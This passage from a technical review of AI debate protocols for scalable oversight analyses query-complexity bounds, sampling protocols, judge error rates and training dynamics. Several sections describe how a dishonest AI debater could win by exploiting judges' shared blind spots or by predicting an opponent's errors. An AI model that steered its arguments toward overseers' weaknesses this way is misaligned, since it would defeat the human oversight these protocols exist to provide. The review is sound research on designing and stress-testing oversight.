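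She also considered the stability condition very strong. As she read the 2025 definition, the error in a conclusion had to be smaller than the largest error in any of its subclaims, which excluded every argument whose errors can accumulate, including any proof that needs all its steps. The corrected definition is formally more lenient because it lets ρ exceed 1. It allows a proof with five necessary steps at each of three levels, with ρ = 5, but the proof's guaranteed payoff is 1/125, one divided by the number of leaves, so the debate does no better than checking a leaf at random. Barnes had anticipated this problem when she stressed the importance of how quickly an overseer exploring the argument gains evidence about who is lying.

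Irving agreed with her assessment and said the next step should be experiments. He thought later studies of debate had been too small or too limited to detect obfuscated arguments, and that this had kept researchers from looking into the details. Barnes wanted experiments in which well-informed judges engage deeply and must reach the right answer very reliably, not just beat a baseline.

Pfau suggested a way to find out how often stable arguments exist. Researchers could ask whether a particular textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, and show the textbook's proof to the debaters but not the judge. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so checking for mathematical errors would not show which proof is the textbook's. The debaters would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

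## How few human judgements suffice, and the proven lower limits

Debate is meant to save the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, February 2026) shows that a judge can settle a computation with a trillion steps by reading only a few dozen bits of the debate, provided the debaters can find any flaw. In October, Li and colleagues proved that when the debaters can't find the flaw, the number of judgements needed can't fall much below a certain limit unless theorists assume more about human judgement.

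### How much of a debate the judge must read

The debate query complexity of a type of question is the number of bits a judge must read to reach the right verdict whenever the honest debater plays perfectly. The bits may come from the question or from the transcript, which can be as long as the debaters like.

Suppose the answer is the output of a circuit with 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her list or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the 40 bits that name the gate and the three bits Alice listed for its output and two inputs, 43 bits in total. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, so doubling the circuit's size adds only one bit.

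This resembles the full-transcript protocol of 2023, with the judge's reading counted in bits. The main theorem goes further and shows that judges who read O(log n) bits can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a hint of polynomial length that can depend only on the question's length.

One half of the proof starts from the 2018 debate, in which the judge runs a polynomial-time program on the transcript. The judge can leave this work to the debaters by having Alice write out the program's run gate by gate and Bob name a mistake. If the program takes n³ gates, the judge reads 3 log₂ n + 3 bits, or about 63 for a question a million bits long. The other half shows that judges who read so few bits can't decide anything harder. A judge who reads only a·log₂ n bits can look at fewer than nᵃ different places across all possible debates. A debate of polynomial length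 is therefore enough, and the hint sheet can be a table of polynomial size that lists where the judge looks after each reading.

The paper's conclusion gives a lower figure, around 20 bits for a million-bit question, however hard the problem is. But 20 is the minimum for questions whose answer depends on every bit, since a judge who reads fewer can't reach a million different places. The proof shows that 43 bits are enough for a circuit of n² gates, and 63 for one of n³. For a judge who reads at random and may be wrong a third of the time, the minimum is still about 17. Proving a higher minimum would be hard, because a proof that some NP problem needs log₂ n + 6 bits would also show that the problem needs circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best existing proof of that kind gives about 5n.

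In this model, both debaters have unlimited computing power. The trillion-gate example doesn't need it, because an ordinary computer can evaluate every gate. The PSPACE result does, so it shares the 2018 theorem's weakness when Bob can't find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open the case of debaters with limited computing power, as well as questions that call for human judgement. The 43 bits don't require human judgement, since a computer can check a logic gate.

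### Sampling subclaims instead of finding the flaw

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice splits a claim into subclaims, and everyone agrees in advance on a simple rule for combining their answers. Alice first answers the main question. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers yes or no to each. If her answers don't combine to give the answer she is defending, she loses.
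2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above a limit ρ, which the designers set in advance, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion. Alice defends her answer to it in the next round.

After d rounds, the judge rules on the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches the ruling.

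Bob gives each subclaim a weight. If reversing some set of Alice's answers would change the conclusion, the weights of the corresponding subclaims must add up to at least 1. Bob chooses the weights that meet this condition with the smallest total. That total is the fractional block sensitivity, which equals the ρ of prover–estimator debate. He then picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight.

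Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice names 66 that she says do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers are correct and support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can therefore give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the other papers no weight. The weights add up to 66/17, or about 3.9, close to the value of 4 that Li and colleagues give for a two-thirds majority. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than one-in-four chance of picking one that Alice is wrong about.

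The same reasoning works for any combining rule. If Alice's answer to the main question is wrong, she loses with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, whatever she does. The proof follows her through one round:

- Alice is defending a wrong answer. Her answers to the subclaims lead to it, or she would already have lost, while the correct answers would lead to the right one.
- Correcting all her mistakes would therefore change the conclusion, so the subclaims she answered wrongly have a total weight of at least 1.
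- All the weights together add up to at most ρ, or she would have failed the sensitivity check. Bob therefore picks one of her mistakes with probability at least 1/ρ.
- If he does, she starts the next round defending a wrong answer again.

Over d rounds, these chances multiply to at least ρ⁻ᵈ. If Alice reaches the last subclaim with a wrong answer, the judge rules against her.

Suppose each paper's standing depends on a similar vote over 99 pieces of evidence, and each of those on 99 more. The full argument then has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. With ρ = 4, the overseer catches a false answer in one run with probability at least 1/64. Repeating the debate 293 times with fresh random picks raises that probability to at least 99%. The table gives the corresponding figures for other three-level arguments.

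| What Alice says at each split | ρ, rounded up | Minimum chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers support the claim; 50 are needed | 2 | 1/8 | 35 |
| 66 support it; 50 are needed | 4 | 1/64 | 293 |
| 55 support it; 50 are needed | 10 | 1/1,000 | 4,603 |
| 50 support it; 50 are needed | 50 | 1/125,000 | about 576,000 |
| All 99 parts hold; all are needed | 99 | 1/970,299 | about 4.5 million |

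In the last case, the judge would do better to read every leaf once.

Bob's strategy doesn't depend on Alice's, so honesty is a dominant strategy. The guarantee is worst-case because the theorem applies to each question separately. But with ρ = 4 and three levels, a liar may win a single run with probability 63/64.

Bob also needs much less computing power than the proof for prover–estimator debate allows him. With 99 subclaims, the bound of Brown-Cohen and colleagues includes a factor of 2²⁹⁷. That factor disappears for a majority vote, because Bob can find the weights with one division. A complicated combining rule may be harder for him, because up to 2⁹⁹ sets of answers could each impose a condition on the weights.

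Honest Alice has the harder job because she has to answer 99 subclaims correctly in every round, or about 87,000 over 293 runs. If she is wrong on 1% of the leaves Bob reaches, and the overseer rejects her answer after a single loss, she wins all 293 runs only about 5% of the time.

The figure of 293 judgements also leaves out approving the splits. Somebody has to confirm that these 99 papers settle the claim, and Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify this. If a person approves every split, 293 runs could take 587 approvals: one for the first split, which all the runs can share, and two for each run.

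### Why no checker can do much better

Li and colleagues also proved a lower limit on how many questions the judgement oracle must answer. They treat the judge and an honest Bob as a single checker. The checker sees the whole tree of subclaims and can talk to Alice as much as it likes, but it can learn the correct answer at a leaf only by asking the oracle. If the leaves are all different questions and every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that errs with probability at most ε must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions. For the three-level example with 66 supporting papers and an error rate of 1%, the lower limit is about 60 questions, compared with the protocol's 293.

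The reason is easiest to see in a contract with 970,299 clauses that must all be sound. If the checker asks about 1,000 of them, at least one clause has at most about a 0.1% chance of being checked. Suppose a second contract differs only in having a defect in that clause, and a lying Alice describes it exactly as an honest Alice would describe the first. The checker can tell the two apart only by asking about that clause, so it gives both contracts the same verdict at least about 99.9% of the time. To overturn a majority vote, Alice has to lie about many leaves instead of one, which makes her easier to catch. The general proof shows that she can always choose a set of lies such that m questions have at most an m/ρᵈ chance of hitting any of them.

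This limit applies to the total number of questions that Bob and the judge ask, not the number of human judgements. Li and colleagues point out that doubly efficient debate could settle the same tree with one query by the judge, but the debaters would have to work through all qᵈ leaves. Working through 970,299 leaves may be practical if Bob can predict the raters' rulings accurately. He could then also use the sampling protocol, check 293 leaves himself and pass on only a disputed one.

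The limit matters more when even the debaters can't read the whole tree. With ten levels and 99 subclaims under each claim, the argument has about 9 × 10¹⁹ leaves. If ρ is 4, about 4.8 million runs still give a 99% chance of detection, which might be feasible for a model but not for human raters. If every part is necessary, sampling takes no fewer checks than reading every leaf.

### Which arguments the limit rules out

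Long chains of necessary steps are the clearest case. Splitting the chain differently doesn't help. If Alice halves a 1,024-step argument ten times, each split has a sensitivity of only 2, but these multiply to 2¹⁰, which is 1,024 again. A contract that one bad clause can ruin has this form, as does a program that is secure only if none of its functions has an exploitable bug. Close votes are nearly as bad, as are exact counts, where an error in any part changes the total.

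The difficulty affects only one side of these questions. To show that a contract is unsafe, Alice only has to name a defective clause. The sensitivity is then 1, and the judge reads that clause. Checking a claim that something has no flaws therefore takes the judge much more work than checking a claim that it has one, at least when a single flaw settles the matter.

The limit also counts only steps that need the oracle. A mathematical proof written in Lean can have a million necessary steps, and a computer can check them all without any human judgement. The leaves must be different questions too, because if all 99 parts of an argument depend on the same question, one answer settles them all.

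Real questions often fall in between. A lawyer who has found a standard clause unenforceable in one contract can make a good guess about a slightly reworded version in another. In the black-box model, the answer to one question gives no information about any other, so no protocol can use such a connection. Barnes's hope that well-informed debaters could see where a flaw would be, if there were one, depends on such connections. The lower limit does not rule out her hope, but it shows that proving it would require a different model of human judgement.

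Li and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They suggest looking for protocols that use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or for a weaker version of the black-box assumption. They doubt that the algebraic methods behind IP = PSPACE would work for human judgement.

### Adding structure and removing the opponent

Chen and colleagues assume some structure in exchange for dropping the second debater. In their main setting, the computation is robust to errors in up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers. One version of their protocol works like this:

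1. The prover carries out the whole computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. She sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents her from changing it later.
2. She uses a standard cryptographic protocol to prove that the program reaches her conclusion from the answers on that list.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, has her reveal them and puts the same questions to the oracle.

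If the prover's conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be false, and the chance that every random check misses them is less than 14%. The judge needs 20 checks if ε is 10% and 200 if it is 1%, and can repeat the protocol to be more certain. This works only against a prover who can't break the cryptography. Another version doesn't use cryptography, but the number of checks it needs grows with the number of stages at which new questions depend on earlier answers.

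In the three-level example, where Alice counts 66 of 99 papers in her favour, at least 17³ = 4,913 of the 970,299 leaves must be false to overturn the conclusion, or about 0.5%. A judge who samples leaves uniformly at random needs about 900 checks for a 99% chance of detecting a false one. With Bob's weighted sampling, the judge needs 293, because Bob skips the papers Alice doesn't count.

An ordinary program could play Bob's part in that protocol whenever the weights are easy to calculate. The overseer would then not have to trust a second AI system either, but would need a ruling from the judge in every run. The single-prover protocols divide the work similarly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the verifier as an efficient algorithm that needs only a few human judgements. Chen and colleagues need the whole computation fixed at the start, whereas Alice can choose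 her splits as the debate goes on.

Their other setting needs only one query, even for a chain in which every step is necessary, but it requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all her questions and another that encodes all the answers. Applying the oracle to the first polynomial gives the second if all the answers are true. Otherwise, the result differs from the second polynomial almost everywhere, because different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points. The judge therefore only has to compare the two at one random point.

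That point is almost always a mathematical blend of the original questions rather than one of them, and the oracle has to be able to answer it. A designer can extend a database to answer such blends, but no rater can say whether a blend of two contract clauses protects the client. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards protocols for oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

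Guan and colleagues keep the robustness assumption but replace the cryptographic fingerprint with rewinding. Before asking for each entry, the judge returns the prover to the moment she completed her list, so the list is effectively fixed. After a one-time preparation for each program, the judge's work depends mainly on ε and the length of the question and answer, and hardly at all on the size of the computation.

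Their MNIST experiment, in which the judge needed about 76 queries, is a weak test of this. Each computation took a majority vote over a classifier's predictions on random six-pixel views of one image. The researchers used 50 images for which a vote over 256 views gave the correct digit and would still have done so if an eighth of the predictions had changed. They acknowledge that a judge could have estimated such a vote without a prover by sampling about as many views. The protocol would be useful for computations that choose later questions based on earlier answers or process the answers further, but the experiment included neither.

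### Whether human judgement has the required structure

Chen and colleagues expect human judgement to be robust, which is plausible when many separate considerations support the same conclusion, as in the vote over 99 papers. When the conclusion depends on every step in a chain, their remedy of asking several people each question backfires, much as extra witnesses did in prover–estimator debate. With one rater for each of a contract's 1,000 clauses, a dishonest prover has to misreport 0.1% of the answers to overturn the result. With 99 raters and a majority vote on each clause, the prover has to misreport only 0.05%, so the judge needs about twice as many random checks to find a lie.

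The K-Lipschitz condition of the 2023 protocol doesn't help with this contract either. Like stability and robustness, it limits how much small errors can change a conclusion, so a conclusion that depends on every part does badly on all three.

Nobody has measured how common such conclusions are among the tasks that overseers care about. Chen and colleagues list this as a question for experiments, and also ask for a theory of when redundancy makes a task robust. Another open problem is that their judge needs a description of the computation, even if the computation is too long to carry out. This excludes tasks that people want an AI system to do because they don't know how. Li and colleagues relax this requirement by letting Alice devise the splits, but people still have to recognise that her subclaims would settle the question.

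## Judges who err on small steps

Every debate protocol described so far ends with a ruling on one small question, such as whether study 412 contains a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present this as a strength of debate, since the judge only has to understand a narrow claim about one piece of the work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes scalable oversight in general as reducing hard problems to easier ones where overseers can rely on human judgement. The theorems assume that they can. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the judge never errs. In the 2023 protocol for raters who disagree, each answer is an independent draw with a fixed probability.

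Real rulings also go wrong in other ways. A tired rater may misread a table that most people would read correctly, or a whole profession may overlook the same statistical mistake. A debater that notices the profession's mistake can build its argument around it, so the mistake then appears far more often in debates than in ordinary work.

### Random slips

In the three-level argument, one run catches a dishonest Alice with probability 1/64. If the judge is perfect, honest Alice never loses, so the overseer can run the debate 293 times and reject Alice's answer if she loses even once. But if the judge rules wrongly on a random 1% of leaves, honest Alice loses at least one run, and her answer is rejected, about 95% of the time, just as if she had got 1% of the leaves wrong herself.

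The overseer can do better by counting losses. Honest Alice now loses 1% of runs. Dishonest Alice loses if the debate reaches a false leaf and the judge rules correctly, or if it reaches a true leaf and the judge slips:

1/64 × 0.99 + 63/64 × 0.01 ≈ 2.5%.

Over 1,500 runs, honest Alice loses about 15 times and dishonest Alice about 38 times. If the overseer rejects any answer with 25 or more losses, the chance of a wrong verdict is about 1% in either case.

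More generally, let p₀ and p₁ be the loss rates of honest and dishonest Alice. Using the normal approximation, the number of runs needed for a 1% error each way is

n ≈ [2.33 × (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

| Judge's error rate | Honest Alice loses | Dishonest Alice loses | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2.5% | about 1,500 |
| 5% | 5% | 6.4% | about 5,900 |
| 10% | 10% | 11.3% | about 13,000 |
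| 20% | 20% | 20.9% | about 40,000 |
| 30% | 30% | 30.6% | about 117,000 |

Counting also requires the overseer to know the judge's error rate quite precisely. Honest Alice loses 2% of runs if the judge errs 2% of the time, and dishonest Alice loses almost the same share, 2.05%, if the judge errs 0.5% of the time. An overseer who knows only that the error rate is between 0.5% and 2% can't tell these cases apart, however many runs there are.

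Random slips are manageable if different judges make them independently on the same leaf, because the overseer can then use a remedy that takes much less work. The overseer puts each ruling against Alice to two more judges and lets it stand only if all three agree. At an error rate of 1%, an honest Alice then loses one run in a million, and 302 runs catch a dishonest Alice 99% of the time. When Alice is honest, the extra judges add only about six rulings across all 302 runs.

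### Errors that every judge shares

Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of overlooking a particular flaw. The majority of 101 such raters overlooks it about 98% of the time, so adding raters makes the wrong ruling more likely.

A small number of errors shared by all judges can also defeat the whole protocol. In the three-level argument, Alice can defend a false conclusion with only 4,913 false leaves out of 970,299. If every judge wrongly accepts those leaves, she wins every run even if the judges are right about the other 99.5%, so no number of repeated runs would expose her.

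Random errors would almost never line up like this, but Alice chooses how to split each claim, so she can look for papers with the flaw that judges overlook. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly predicts that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation pressure will concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Training debaters on the judges' rulings could make this worse.

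Bob can exploit shared errors too. In the full-transcript protocol, if Alice writes the truth about all 1,000 studies, Bob can defeat her with a single study that the raters misjudge. To be safe, she has to record the raters' mistaken answer, and the theorem counts this as honest play. In the sampling protocol, the overseer can at least have an ordinary program draw the leaf, so that Bob can't choose one that suits him.

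### Which errors a protocol could tolerate

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) examined how much human error a better protocol could tolerate. Debate can only reproduce the full computation's conclusion, so he first requires that computation to give a safe answer despite human error.

The computation can average out random noise by repeating the same question enough times, but avoiding a systematic error requires different questions. For example, if raters can't spot a statistical flaw by reading a paper, the designers might have them answer whether a rerun with a standard method gave the same result. This works only if the designers know about the raters' weakness.

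If judges are systematically biased, their bias can become part of the standard of correctness. Irving points out in a comment that such bias can make the full computation unsafe even before debate training is involved. His example is AI systems that do safety research under scalable oversight, since people like to be optimistic that new safety schemes will work. If judges share that optimism, a debate about a new scheme can reach the same conclusion as the full computation and still be too favourable to the scheme.

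Irving's proposal covers a case between these two, in which people make a limited number of systematic errors and nobody knows where. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and adds a rule to the debate:

1. Bob chooses a classifier that marks some questions as ones that people get wrong. It may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ.
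2. Whenever the debate needs a human answer to a marked question, Bob may replace that answer with any other.

If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any fraction ε of the questions. The people's real mistakes are one of the sets Bob could have marked, so her argument also survives them. In the three-level example, suppose μ gives each of the 970,299 leaves equal weight and Alice's 66 supporting items at each split are all sound. Bob has to change 4,913 answers, about 0.5% of the total, to overturn her conclusion, so she wins if ε is 0.4% and loses if it is 1%.

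The result depends heavily on μ. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters bring to them. Debaters might concentrate on strange questions that people would rarely receive otherwise, and people could get most of those wrong while having an excellent record overall. An overseer can observe which questions the debaters raise, but would still have to assume that people rarely err on them.

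Using the normal distribution can also make the rule too harsh on honest arguments. If people normally receive a billion different questions and ε is 1%, Bob may mark ten million of those questions. That is enough to cover every leaf in Alice's argument, so she loses even if people would have answered every leaf correctly. Wei Dai raised this objection in a comment on the post, using the example of an oracle that knows whether any given program halts. The questions relevant to one program are such a small share of all possible questions that Bob could rewrite all of their answers.

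Bob's classifier is also far too large to write down in practice. Irving suggests taking a snapshot of Bob, named Cliff, and asking fresh copies of Cliff whether to reject each question. The judge would test Cliff on samples from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. This is the cross-examination idea from 2019, but here Cliff must have worked out in advance which answers to reject across the whole debate. Irving acknowledges that this could be very hard and leaves open how the protocol would behave with debaters of limited computing power.

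Dai also asked how anyone could verify ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that developers could sometimes pay larger teams of experts to take more time and use their answers as a check, if the developers also know μ. Or they could raise ε until the system stops making progress on the task they care about, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this second option "isn't amazing". That method sets the margin of safety by how much usefulness developers will give up, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

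Another commenter thought a single error fraction was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or facing manipulation, and their mistakes also depend on their skill and the task. Manipulation is especially troublesome because the manipulator chooses the direction of the errors.

### Two bounds for a fallible checker

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc put the human's mistakes inside the theorem in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026). Their protocol has one AI system defending a claim and one person checking it, with no opponent. The person checks one detail per round, rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once enough checks have passed. Two numbers describe each round:

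- q is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly.
- c is a lower limit on the chance that the person does carry it out correctly.

A false claim therefore passes a round with probability at most q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q). Each passed check multiplies a running evidence score by 1/q̄, and the person accepts when the score reaches 1/δ. The first theorem limits the probability that the person accepts a false claim to δ, however the AI system adapts its answers. The second guarantees that the person accepts a true claim with probability at least the product of a × c over all rounds, where a is a lower limit on the chance that an honest system gives an adequate answer. Adding checks therefore gives more protection against false claims but weakens the guarantee that true ones are accepted.

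Their worked example is a claim that two large tables of numbers, A and B, multiply to give a third, C. The person draws a random list t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct. If the claim is false, the two results differ at least half the time, so q is 1/2. For each random check, they assume that c is about 0.99 and a is 0.99. For the full multiplication, which is more taxing for the person, they assume that c is about 0.94 and that the AI system always answers adequately, so a is 1. The figures are as follows:

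| Way of checking | Chance of accepting a false claim, at most | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |

Suppose the judge should accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Five random checks meet both targets, but the full multiplication does not. With four checks, the judge would accept too many false claims, and with six, the judge would no longer be guaranteed to accept enough true ones. These results depend on the assumed values of c. If the full multiplication is half as taxing as the example supposes, it meets both targets and does better than the five checks on true claims.

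The example also suits the method unusually well, because each check has an even chance of exposing a false claim. Suppose instead that a conference organiser checks a schedule against 100 requirements, one of which may fail, and picks a requirement at random for each check. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, accepting the schedule at δ = 5% takes 332 passed checks. The method then guarantees only a 0.9³³² chance of accepting a correct schedule, which is less than one in a quadrillion. Going through all 100 requirements once would be far easier.

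Debates that catch a lie in 1/64 of runs have the same problem. With q = 63/64, c = 0.99 and δ = 1%, the procedure takes 296 rounds, and a true claim is guaranteed only a 5% chance of being accepted, even if the AI system always answers well. This is close to the earlier result for 293 runs because both procedures reject the claim after a single failure.

Counting is enough to establish the bound q when the draw is random and the list is complete. No such argument establishes c, which has to hold at every point in every possible conversation, including those with an AI system that gives accurate answers but presents them in a way that makes the person more likely to make a mistake. Zhang and colleagues write that a success rate averaged over participants, rounds or tasks is not evidence for such a bound, and that nobody has tested whether people can reliably perform the checks. Their own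 simulations used a language model in place of the person, and it ran none of the prescribed checks. In two tests with a prover told to defend a wrong answer, that model accepted 6.1% and 9.1% of the wrong answers.

### Measured errors on small claims

The most direct test of people judging isolated steps dates from 2020. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, William Saunders's team showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their rulings on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. This is a poor result for a method that depends on people judging small steps well, although these judges had less help than a debate would give them.

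*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on single factual claims about COVID-19. Judges were right 63.2% of the time before an AI debate and 70.1% afterwards. The remaining error rate of about 30% would require around 117,000 runs in the three-level example, even if all the errors were independent. After the debates, judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 were right 71.1% of the time and those with sceptical views 69.0%, so prior views explain little of the remaining error. A well-designed protocol should give judges easier questions than these, but we can't assume that their error rate would be 1%.

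Presentation can also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. Slanting one side's presentation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The study shows that c can depend on the debater as well as on the question, but not whether training would produce the same behaviour, because the researchers told the debaters how to argue.

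Giving judges more assistance may not solve this. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which the assistance tested gave people no overall advantage over simply consulting an already accurate model.

Developers may use AI models as judges instead, and researchers have tested these on much smaller steps. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses mathematical proofs written by AI models, with a human label on every step. According to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), the collection contains 200 proofs of 80 competition problems. The verifiers tested in 2025 accepted the vast majority of steps, including wrong ones. One relatively strong open-source verifier passed a step in which the proof made a general claim but proved it for only one input.

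If a judge accepts 80% of false leaves at random and never rejects a true one, the chance of catching a lie in one run falls from 1/64 to 1/320. About 1,470 runs would make up for that. But the verifiers tended to accept claims with incomplete support rather than err at random, so a dishonest debater could put its false steps in that form.

Newer models also make mistakes in both directions. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones. These verdicts cover whole proofs, so they don't give an error rate for single steps, but they show that a judge can look reliable on true claims because it rejects few proofs.

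Checking each step separately can catch more errors, but it also creates more chances to reject a sound argument. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compared this approach with judging each proof as a whole, using 21 research proofs that experts had already assessed. A model that judged whole proofs caught eight of the ten invalid ones. Step-by-step checking caught all ten, but failed to verify three of the valid proofs.

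Debate can help a model judge if the judge examines what the critic says. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In three pairs, adding a critic reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. It had no effect in the other two, where the critics were no better than the judges at recognising wrong answers and the judges summarised the critics' objections instead of checking them.

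### Leaves with known answers and leaves without

When researchers know the right answers, they can measure how often judges err and in which direction, and check whether different judges make the same mistakes. The test should include debaters trained to exploit the judge, since the error rate that matters is the one on leaves the debaters choose. If a judge rules correctly on 299 randomly drawn leaves in a row, researchers can be 95% confident that the judge's error rate is below 1%. That result applies only to leaves drawn in the same way, and a debater trained for longer may find different ones.

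Without known answers, researchers can still measure how often a judge agrees with itself, but this is easy to mistake for accuracy. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had a model judge 774 cases eight times each. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Repeated judging would therefore change few verdicts, but a judge that consistently missed the same kind of error would agree with itself just as often.

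Consulting different models may not provide independent opinions either. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) gave ten model judges the same evidence on 215 claims with definite reference answers. About 22% of the rulings (476) were abstentions. The judge itself declined to decide in 391 of them, and a validation step changed the judge's verdict to an abstention in the other 85. If abstentions had occurred independently at that rate, we would expect about 18 claims to have none and probably no claims to have seven or more. Instead, 76 claims had none and 26 had seven or more. The judges may share a weakness, or they may have been right to find the evidence insufficient on those 26 claims. The study could not determine which, even with reference answers.

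An overseer could have a larger panel of experts re-examine a random sample of the leaves that trained debaters reach, as in Irving's first option. If the panel disagrees with the original judge, at least one of them is wrong, and the disputed leaves may reveal what the debaters have learned to exploit. If the panel agrees with the judge, both may be right, or both may have made the same mistake.

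## From a proven equilibrium to a trained model

Even if judges never made a mistake, developers would still have to train models to play the honest strategy. Training adjusts a model a little after each batch of debates. The model may never reach the honest equilibrium, and developers who can't check the answers may not notice.

### Reading accuracy from Alice's payoff

For prover–estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that "one can read off whether training has succeeded" from Alice's average payoff.

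By the soundness half of their theorem, some Bob of limited size holds her average payoff, v, to

v ≤ P / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where P is the fraction of questions that she answers correctly, ρ is the stability limit, d is the number of splits and η is a small margin. The term 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ is the weight of the initial reward. In the paper's full protocol, this is one factor of ρ smaller than the weight of the first round. For three splits and ρ = 2, honest play is therefore worth 1/16, not the 1/8 that it would be worth if the two weights were equal. Solving for P gives

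P ≥ (v − η) · ρᵈ⁺¹.

Suppose η is 1/160 and Alice earns 0.05 on average. Then

P ≥ (0.05 − 0.00625) × 16 = 0.70.

An overseer without an answer key could conclude that Alice is right on at least 70% of the questions.

This method can't establish very high accuracy unless η is tiny. An Alice who never errs earns 1/16 against an honest Bob, but that payoff shows only that she is right at least 90% of the time. To show 99%, η would have to be 1/1,600, which makes the theorem's bound on Bob's size 100 times larger.

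The overseer also needs many debates to measure v. Alice can gain or lose up to one point at the leaf, so her payoff varies much more from debate to debate than the differences that matter here. If its standard deviation is 0.5, measuring v to within 0.005 takes about 38,000 debates, each ending in a human ruling. Even then, the estimate of P is uncertain by eight percentage points either way.

### When the trained Bob is too weak

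The inequality is about a Bob that the theorem proves exists, but developers measure Alice's payoff against the Bob they trained. The conclusion about P follows only if the trained Bob keeps her payoff at least as low as the theorem's Bob would.

Suppose Alice is right on only 40% of the questions. Bob judges the main claims perfectly, so her initial reward averages 0.4/16, or 0.025. But his probabilities at the leaves are off by 2.5 percentage points, and Alice has learned to predict the direction of each error. She says his estimates are about right until the debate reaches a leaf, then bets against him and gains another 0.025 on average. Her average payoff is 0.05, and the formula again gives 70%.

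This happens because the leaf has 16 times the weight of the initial reward, so each percentage point of predictable error at the leaf raises the apparent accuracy by 16 points. With more splits or a larger ρ, the same error raises it more.

If Alice earns more than about 0.069, the formula gives her an accuracy above 100%, which is impossible, so the trained Bob must be weaker than the one in the theorem. A false reading of 70% can't be detected this way, because 70% is a possible accuracy.

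A low payoff is also hard to interpret. At v = 0.01, the formula guarantees only that Alice is right on at least 6% of the questions. She may be right on all of them but have only unstable arguments, like the one for the contract with 1,000 necessary clauses.

An overseer can test a reading by freezing Alice and training new Bobs against her. If one of them lowers her payoff from 0.05 to 0.03, the formula guarantees only 38% instead of the original 70%. If 20 new Bobs all fail to lower it, the 70% still isn't confirmed, because the same training method produced them all and they may all miss the pattern that Alice exploits. To confirm the reading, the overseer would have to know that no Bob within the theorem's size limit could do better. The proof's method of constructing Bob doesn't help, because it needs the correct answers to the subclaims.

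Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates against something close to a best response. This makes a strong Bob more likely but doesn't show that developers have one. Developers can compare the reading with Alice's real accuracy on questions with known answers, but they then have to assume that Bob is equally strong on the questions that nobody can check.

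The sampling protocol of Li and colleagues allows a better reading, although their paper doesn't draw this conclusion. In that protocol, a wrong answer loses a single run with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, whatever Alice does. If she is wrong on a fraction f of questions and loses a fraction l of all runs, then

f ≤ l · ρᵈ.

If ρ = 4, d = 3, and Alice debates 10,000 randomly drawn questions once each without losing, the overseer can be 95% confident that l is below 0.03%, and therefore that f is below 1.9%. Since an ordinary program can often play Bob, this result doesn't depend on Bob's training. It assumes that people approve only valid splits and that judges have no shared blind spot that Alice can exploit.

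### Theorems about reaching an equilibrium

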